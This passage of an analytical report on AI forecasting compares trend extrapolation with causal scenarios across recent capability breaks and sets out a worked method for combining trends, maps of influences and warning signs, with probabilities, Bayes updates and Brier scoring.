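No data series measures the difficulty of open problems, so the size of the break is hard to state. The nearest substitute is FrontierMath, whose problems have known answers, but the result varies widely with where the trend line starts. The best score rose from 40 percent at the end of 2025 to 94 percent in September 2026. On the log-odds scale, that is more than four years of progress at the 2025 pace, which puts AI nearly four years ahead of trend. But the 2025 pace leaves out o3's jump, which came just before the year began. A line that starts a few weeks earlier, at 2 percent, includes that jump and puts AI only about three months ahead.

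The past rate of solutions would have been a worse guide. Dan Mayland, a superforecaster interviewed in Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, notes that the seven problems had been open for roughly a century on average and that people had solved one. That is about one solution in 700 problem-years. At that rate, the chance of solving at least one of the other six between 2025 and 2040 is about 12 percent.

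The experts surveyed by Murphy and colleagues evidently expected AI to change the rate at which Millennium Prize Problems are solved. Their median forecast was a 60 percent chance that AI would solve one, or substantially help to, by 2040, though a quarter of them put the chance above 81 percent and another quarter below 30. For 2030, the median was only about 20 percent. They were also too cautious about FrontierMath. Their median forecast was that AI would score 75 percent in 2030, but it passed that level about four years early.

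Part of the caution came from the rules of the Millennium question. A problem counts as solved only once the Clay Institute recognizes the solution, and the institute waits at least two years after publication. A proof therefore had to appear by the end of 2028 to count for 2030, and OpenAI's proof can't count before September 2028. Mayland gave 2 percent for 2027 for this reason, and that forecast will probably be right even though the proof already exists.

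The question for 2040 now seems very likely to resolve as yes. If it does, the most confident quarter of the panel will have Brier scores below 0.04, and the most doubtful quarter will have scores above 0.49. The Brier score is the squared gap between a probability and the outcome, so lower is better. A good score on this one question wouldn't show that the confident group was well informed, because anyone who believes every bold claim about AI would have got it right too.

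Mayland gave 40 percent for 2030, twice the median. His main reason was a remark by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who had said at the beginning of 2025 that his laboratory might be a year and a half from solving a Millennium problem. Press coverage later suggested that the problem was Navier–Stokes. Hassabis's forecast was remarkably good, since the solution came after about 20 months, though from a rival. It rested on inside knowledge of a research programme, not on trend extrapolation or a causal-structural scenario. Mayland had to decide how far to trust a chief executive with an obvious interest in sounding optimistic.

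Another public forecast moved in the wrong direction. Metaculus' *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (2024) is about when AI will settle a Millennium problem alone and have the result published in a peer-reviewed journal. The median answer was December 2033 in January 2025. By June 2026, less than three months before OpenAI's proof, it had slipped to December 2035. The median gave no warning of the proof, though only 17 people had answered and the wait for a journal adds some delay.

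Mathematical results that summer gave clues that the Navier–Stokes proof might be coming. Smithsonian Magazine notes that an OpenAI model had already solved a problem Paul Erdős posed in 1946. In July, Alpöge used Claude Fable 5 to settle the Jacobian conjecture, a question about equations built from polynomials, as Fortune (2026) reported seven weeks before the proof. By late August, mathematicians were telling Scientific American that a Millennium problem once thought to be centuries out of reach might be solved next.

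Scenario writers said little about mathematics. The British government's "Take-Off" scenario implies great proofs along with nearly everything else, so it gets no credit for specificity. No known scenario or map singled out famous open problems.

### The cases side by side

The times in the table run from publication to the event.

| Case | Size of the break | Trends beforehand | Scenarios, maps and causal arguments beforehand |
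|---|---|---|---|
| Deep learning, 2012 | 3 to 5 years ahead of a two-point trend | No forecast known | Bengio and LeCun: right technology, no date or size (5 years) |
| Plateau, predicted from 2021 | Did not happen | Thompson and colleagues: false alarm outside image recognition | Marcus: false alarm, though undated |
| Reasoning models, 2024 | A jump, then progress 2 to 3 times as fast | Aschenbrenner, using Jones's measurements: rough size, no date (3 months) | Kokotajlo: right mechanism and period, no size (37 months) |
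| Mythos, April 2026 | About 7 months ahead | AI Security Institute: right direction, too slow (2 months) | *AI 2027*: right link, disputed date (12 months) |
| Withdrawal of Anthropic's models, June 2026 | A lasting change of policy | Sixteen hands-off months pointed the wrong way | *AI 2027*: tighter state control, wrong trigger and date (14 months); Just Security: executive discretion (4 days) |
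| Proofs, autumn 2026 | From 3 months to nearly 4 years ahead on FrontierMath | No forecast of the break known | None known |

Trends had only a weak advantage over maps on the size and timing of technical change, though one might expect trends to do better there and maps to do better on breaks caused by actors. Only trends showed how large a technical break was, and usually only after it had happened. The one regularly updated trend that was in place beforehand, for hacking, was too low. Neither method gave a precise date for any of the four technical breaks. Hassabis, who used neither method, came closest to the right dates.

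Causal stories predicted technical breaks better than expected. They described reasoning models three years ahead and the link from coding to hacking a year ahead, while trend-based warnings of the same breaks came three months and two months ahead, respectively. Extrapolating a trend requires measurements, which don't yet exist for a new kind of model. A causal story can be built from any plausible next step for developers, which also makes it easy to write one that turns out to be wrong.

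One case is too few to judge how well the methods anticipate breaks caused by actors. In that case, the narratives predicted the right direction but the wrong event, and the most specific warning came four days before the break. MICMAC, MACTOR and cross-impact balance can't be scored because no known study used any of them to address one of these breaks in advance, so all the credit in the last column goes to essays and narratives.

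The credit also goes largely to Kokotajlo, who wrote the 2021 story and led the team behind *AI 2027*. People still read the 2021 story because so much of it came true, but many other stories about AI must have appeared that year, and nobody has graded them. Choosing cases in which a break occurred also favours whoever predicted one, and the plateau is the only one of the six cases that could count against them. A fairer test would take every AI scenario published in a given year and check each break it named, including the dull ones, against what happened.

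## How to combine maps, trends and warning signs

Causal stories have been more useful for identifying breaks early, and trends have been more useful for measuring them. A forecaster can therefore take the numbers from a trend and use a map to list what could change those numbers.

1. Write down the decision the forecast is for, the last date for making it, and the period it concerns.
2. Choose a measured series that matters to the decision and extend it over that period. This is the baseline.
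3. Use a map of influences to list what could speed up, slow or stop the series. A MICMAC ranking can suggest where to look, though it contains no dates. Keep the few breaks that would change the decision.
4. For each break, name an observable warning sign that should appear early enough to act on.
5. Give the baseline and each break a probability, so that they add up to 100 percent.
6. Set dates for reviewing the forecast, and thresholds that would bring a review forward.
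7. Record all of this, including who decides whether a sign has appeared, and score the forecast when the result is known.

### A worked example

Suppose a government agency will need new safety rules if the time horizon of AI agents grows more than 32-fold in the next two years. Writing the rules takes a year. The horizon has been doubling every six months, so the baseline for the two years is four doublings, or 16-fold growth.

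The agency's map contains two breaks in the trend that could begin after one year. AI systems may take over enough research to cut the horizon's doubling time to three months, or a chip shortage may lengthen it to twelve. In every case, the horizon grows fourfold in the first year. The probabilities are assumptions.

| Doubling time in the second year | Probability | Growth over two years |
|---|---|---|
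| 3 months | 20% | 64-fold |
| 6 months | 60% | 16-fold |
| 12 months | 20% | 8-fold |

The median is still 16-fold, but the mean is 0.2 × 64 + 0.6 × 16 + 0.2 × 8 = 24-fold. The mean is higher because the two breaks are equally likely, but the faster one adds far more growth than the slower one removes. Someone whose costs rise in proportion to the horizon should budget from the mean. The agency cares mostly about the 20 percent chance of 64-fold growth, which neither the median nor the mean shows.

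To have rules ready after two years, the agency must start work after one, just when the acceleration would begin. The series can't give a warning by then. Even with a three-month doubling time, the horizon would take six months to reach twice its old trend, and METR's estimates for single models have often been uncertain by about a factor of two. A slowdown would take a year to bring the horizon down to half its trend. The agency therefore needs a sign from outside the series, such as two leading laboratories reporting that AI systems run most of their experiments without human help.

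Suppose this sign would appear in time before 75 percent of accelerations, but also in 15 percent of cases without one. If it appears, the probability of an acceleration rises from 20 to 56 percent:

(0.2 × 0.75) / (0.2 × 0.75 + 0.8 × 0.15) = 0.56

The median then jumps to 64-fold. If the first year passes without the sign, the probability falls to 7 percent.

Whether the warning sign matters depends on how much writing the rules costs compared with the harm they would prevent in an acceleration. If it costs a quarter as much, the agency should start when the probability of an acceleration is above 25 percent, which here means only if the sign appears. If it costs a twentieth as much, the agency should write the rules whether or not the sign appears, and watching for it would be wasted effort.

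To score the forecast, the agency can count growth above 32-fold as an acceleration and growth below about 11-fold as a slowdown, which are the halfway points on a logarithmic scale. With three possible outcomes, the Brier score is the sum of the three squared gaps between the forecast probabilities and the result, counting the outcome that occurs as 1 and the others as 0. The forecast scores 0.24 if the trend holds and 1.04 if either break occurs. A forecaster who put 100 percent on the baseline would score 0 if the trend holds and 2 if it breaks. Over many such forecasts, adding the branches improves the score only if the trend breaks more than one time in five, so the agency could tell from its record whether the map had improved its forecasts.

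### Finding the milestones that unlock others

The example assumes that the agency already knows what to watch for. *Artificial Canaries* (Cremer and Whittlestone, 2021) proposes a way to find warning signs, which it calls "canaries" after the birds that warned coal miners of bad air.

Experts first name milestones on the way to some major event. Each expert should be asked only about their own field. A machine-learning researcher can describe the limits of the methods they use, and a psychologist can say which human abilities machines lack. Overcoming each limitation becomes a milestone. The experts then draw an arrow from one milestone to another wherever progress on the first would allow progress on the second. They can draw separate maps and merge them in a moderated discussion, or draw one together and vote on disputed arrows. Finally, they mark the canaries, which are milestones that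 have many outgoing arrows or that lie on the only route to something important.

For example, people who run online political campaigns might report that voters stop replying once they realise they are talking to a bot. The bottleneck for automated manipulation would then be language ability, and language experts could map the skills leading to it.

Cremer and Whittlestone also tried the method on "high-level machine intelligence", meaning AI that matches an average adult on the main cognitive abilities needed for economically relevant work. They used interviews in which 25 experts, from fields including computer science and neuroscience, had described what held machine learning back. The published list has 34 limitations. But the two authors drew the arrows alone, so the trial left out the group discussion that is supposed to make the map reliable, and they call their map "far from definitive".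 It produced three canaries:

- Variable binding is the ability to attach a symbol or placeholder to something so that it can be reused. The authors expected it to unlock grammar, mathematical reasoning, concept formation and flexible memory.
- Flexible memory is the ability to store knowledge, retrieve it in new situations and update it. In the Cremer and Whittlestone appendix, arrows lead from it to continual learning, the reinterpretation of old data, analogical reasoning and acting in environments where rewards come long after actions.
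- Positing unobservables is the ability to use concepts that are not visible in a scene, such as number or intention.

### The three canaries in 2026

Language models can now bind variables in many settings. If a prompt lists what is in boxes A, B and C, a model can find the contents of box B by matching the second box with the second item. *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes this method, which works whatever the boxes contain.

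Variable binding does not seem to need a special design. Li and Webb (2026), in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, trained networks to complete patterns such as ABA and ABB made of arbitrary tokens. They then altered the networks' internal activity to swap the roles of A and B, and checked whether the answer changed to match. The answer almost never changed to match in networks trained on 200 examples, but always did in networks trained on 100,000. Simpler networks without a transformer's attention mechanism showed the same behaviour. A forecaster who was waiting for a new architecture as the sign of variable binding would probably have missed it.

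AI systems can now also handle grammar and mathematical reasoning, as the map implies. But binding gave no usable warning of these abilities. GPT-3 was already writing grammatical English in 2020, before the paper came out, and when researchers identified the binding mechanisms in models, those models could already do much of what binding was supposed to make possible.

AI agents have only partly achieved flexible memory. *Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on sequences of related problems and compared their scores with those of the same agents starting afresh on each problem, to separate learning from general ability. The best system achieved about 25 percent of the improvement available to it. Keeping the whole history in the model's context worked better than dedicated memory tools, and agents often persisted in early mistakes.

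*Continual Learning Exam* (2026) tested newer models on 120 professional tasks, each with five levels that build on one another. The best system, Claude Code with Opus 5, passed 47.7 percent of the levels and completed all five in 23.3 percent of the tasks. Some of those failures may reflect hard tasks rather than poor memory. The test kept the models' weights fixed, so agents could carry lessons forward only in notes, saved skills and other stored information.

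Yet by METR's measure, agents already succeed about half the time on tasks that take people about a working week, and such tasks often require them to act long before they learn the result. The definition of flexible memory is too loose to settle whether these agents have it. If written notes and a long context count, this canary appeared some time ago. If they don't, agents have managed without flexible memory, and the arrow on the map is doubtful.

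As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a test that isolates the ability to posit unobservables. Models routinely discuss people's intentions, which might be enough, but the appendix stresses representing and navigating environments, which is a harder standard.

The map identified abilities that mattered, but nobody could have put a date on a warning from any of the three canaries. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) describes two ways such signs fail. The event may follow the sign sooner than expected, or it may happen without the sign. Variable binding resembles the first failure, and flexible memory may be an example of the second.

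These results are stronger evidence against a map drawn by two people than against the full procedure, which nobody seems to have carried out. Cremer and Whittlestone saw that a canary might leave little time to prepare, and suggested adding time estimates to the map's arrows. They would rather tolerate some false alarms than miss a major change. They also warned that a good map could speed up AI development by showing researchers what to work on.

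### Mapping dozens of scenarios

*Alternative Techniques for Mapping Paths to HLAI* (Gruetzemacher and Paradice, 2019) describes a 2009 workshop where 13 specialists tried to draw a roadmap to human-level AI. They found it hard to agree on a route and tended to favour ones that suited their own research. They ended up with a loose map of seven milestones, from learning video games to passing a test of general employment. Ten years later, AI had arguably covered about half of the map.

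Gruetzemacher and Paradice propose scenario network mapping, a technique developed by Dennis List. About 20 people spend several days building 30 to 50 scenarios, whereas most scenario methods produce two to eight. The scenarios form a network, with arrows showing which scenarios could lead to others. Each scenario is part of a larger one and contains smaller ones. For example, "AI automates research" could contain separate scenarios for writing code, running experiments and choosing problems.

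The network can hold several routes to the same outcome, so participants don't have to agree on the best one, which was the difficulty at the 2009 workshop. A scenario that lies on most of the routes is an obvious candidate for a canary. But Gruetzemacher and Paradice did not try the technique on AI. They call the workshop's failure the best evidence for the technique, but this is a weak argument because the failure of one method doesn't show that another will work. They also acknowledge that such techniques usually deal with markets and innovation, not with the technical parts of a system. A forecaster would still have to reduce the 40 connected scenarios to a few branches, because there are too many to assign credible probabilities to.

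### Signs with a known error rate

Few proposed warning signs come with a count of their false alarms. Khanbayov and Kurban (2026), in *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research*, provide one for a signal based on 80,814 papers from five AI conferences. Their signal flags a topic that meets four criteria:

- It first reached three papers a year within the past three years.
- Its count grew at least 2.5-fold in one of the last two years.
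- It appeared at three or more of the conferences.
- It has between 5 and 300 papers a year.

They set the thresholds using data up to 2021, applied them to 223 topics in 2022, and checked which topics surged, meaning their annual count at least tripled by 2025. The signal flagged 71 topics, of which 19 (27 percent) surged, twice the 13.5 percent rate for all topics. It missed 11 of the 30 surges, including interpretability, which was too old to meet the first criterion.

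The test is easier to pass than it looks because the total number of papers grew about 2.3-fold over the same three years, so a topic could triple with only a modest gain in its share. The criteria also drew on known cases, some of which surged after 2021. The signal measures the number of papers, not what AI can do. Applied to 2025 data, it flags "reasoning" as a topic to watch, but OpenAI had already introduced its reasoning model o1 in September 2024.

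A forecaster can still use the published counts to work out how informative such a sign is. The sign flagged 63 percent of the topics that surged and 27 percent of those that didn't. In the agency's example, a sign with those error rates would raise the probability of an acceleration from 20 to 37 percent. That is much lower than the 56 percent for the invented sign, but still high enough to justify starting work on the rules.

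Signs inside a single training run can be much sharper. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (2026) predicts when a language model will form induction heads, components that help it continue repeated patterns. An internal circuit that forms earlier gave a median warning of 975 training steps, compared with 50 for the best rule based on the model's error. The researchers measured false alarms with training runs in which they had blocked the ability from developing. This is a good design, but forecasting this way requires knowing the precursor in advance and having access to the model during training, which outsiders rarely have.

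### When to revise the forecast

Sarma and colleagues suggest that forecasters who expect slow progress should revise their assumptions if AI can complete software projects of several weeks on its own or substantially automates more than half of AI research. The first trigger is fairly easy to track. If METR's time horizon keeps doubling every 3.6 months, it will reach two working weeks in about March 2027, though at only 50 percent reliability. Judging the second depends on whether work that people still guide, like most code changes at Google, counts as automated.

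They advise against "trip wires" that set off a fixed response. AI has passed professional exams and saturated tests designed to last for years, but no single milestone changed policy dramatically. Thresholds are hard to choose in advance, and the right response depends on circumstances nobody can fully foresee. The advice is sensible, but a trigger that only calls for a review is easy to ignore, so the agency could commit beforehand to a small, reversible step, such as hiring the people who would draft the rules.

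Which evidence to wait for depends on the policy. Sarma and colleagues would base security measures on what a model can do before its release, since a dangerous ability matters as soon as it exists. Help for displaced workers can wait for measured effects on jobs, provided the government has already built the programmes. Support for research should continue regardless of the forecasts. Sarma and colleagues also propose forecasting contests on milestones 6 to 24 months away, so that people could learn sooner which forecasters are reliable.

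A further recommendation is to ask forecasters conditional questions, because a 20 percent chance of an acceleration doesn't tell the agency whether it can change that chance. The agency could ask for the probability of an acceleration assuming the government requires safety tests during training, and again assuming it doesn't. If the answers are 12 and 20 percent, the forecasters may think the rule would prevent some accelerations. But the question has to specify that the government adopts the rule for reasons unrelated to the pace of AI progress. Governments are more likely to restrict AI when it is already advancing fast, so otherwise the answers could make restrictions appear to cause acceleration.

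### When one method is enough

Combining methods takes time, and many decisions don't need it.

| Decision | Horizon | Data | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| How much computing power to rent | Six months | Regular usage figures | Extrapolation |
| Whether a benchmark will soon saturate | One year | Several rounds of scores | Extrapolation with a ceiling |
| How to respond if a rival steals a model | Any | No useful series | Role-play |
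| Whether a school reform can survive very different futures | Ten years | Series much shorter than the horizon | Scenarios without probabilities |
| When to start a rule that takes a year to write | Two years | A few years of data, with a recent change of slope | Combination |

Extrapolation is enough when the forecast is short compared with the past record and an error would be easy to correct. Over longer periods, a single trend line can give false confidence. Scenarios are enough when the aim is to find a plan that works in many futures, because the planner doesn't need to know which is most likely. Combining the two is most useful for high-stakes decisions that depend on timing, when there is a trend to extend but good reason to think it may break.

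### How a combined forecast goes wrong

Vague warning signs are probably the most common problem. People can disagree about whether "flexible memory" or "automated research" has arrived. A usable sign specifies a measurement, a threshold and a source that will publish the result. It also helps to have two people apply the definition to a past case and see whether they agree.

Adding branches to a forecast makes it look thorough but reduces its usefulness. With five independent trend breaks, each with a 20 percent chance of occurring, the chance that none occurs is only 33 percent. Ten independent warning signs, each with a 15 percent chance of a false alarm, give an 80 percent chance of at least one false alarm, and people who keep receiving false alarms will eventually stop responding.

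A forecaster can also count the same cause twice. Recent trends already include some of AI's help with AI research, so extending the recent rate and then adding a branch in which that help begins will make the forecast too high.

The probabilities may rest on little evidence. For example, AI Impacts' count of past changes of slope can't justify a 20 percent probability for a particular year. An honest forecaster gives a range and checks whether the decision changes within it. If the agency had to decide today, it would wait if the probability were 10 percent and start if it were 30 percent.

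Waiting for a reliable warning sign makes the agency's decision depend less on its initial probability. With the hypothetical sign, the agency starts if the sign appears and holds off if it doesn't, whether its initial probability was 10, 20 or 30 percent. A sign only as reliable as the publication signal would raise 10 percent to just 21 percent, below the agency's threshold, so its initial probability would again determine what it does.
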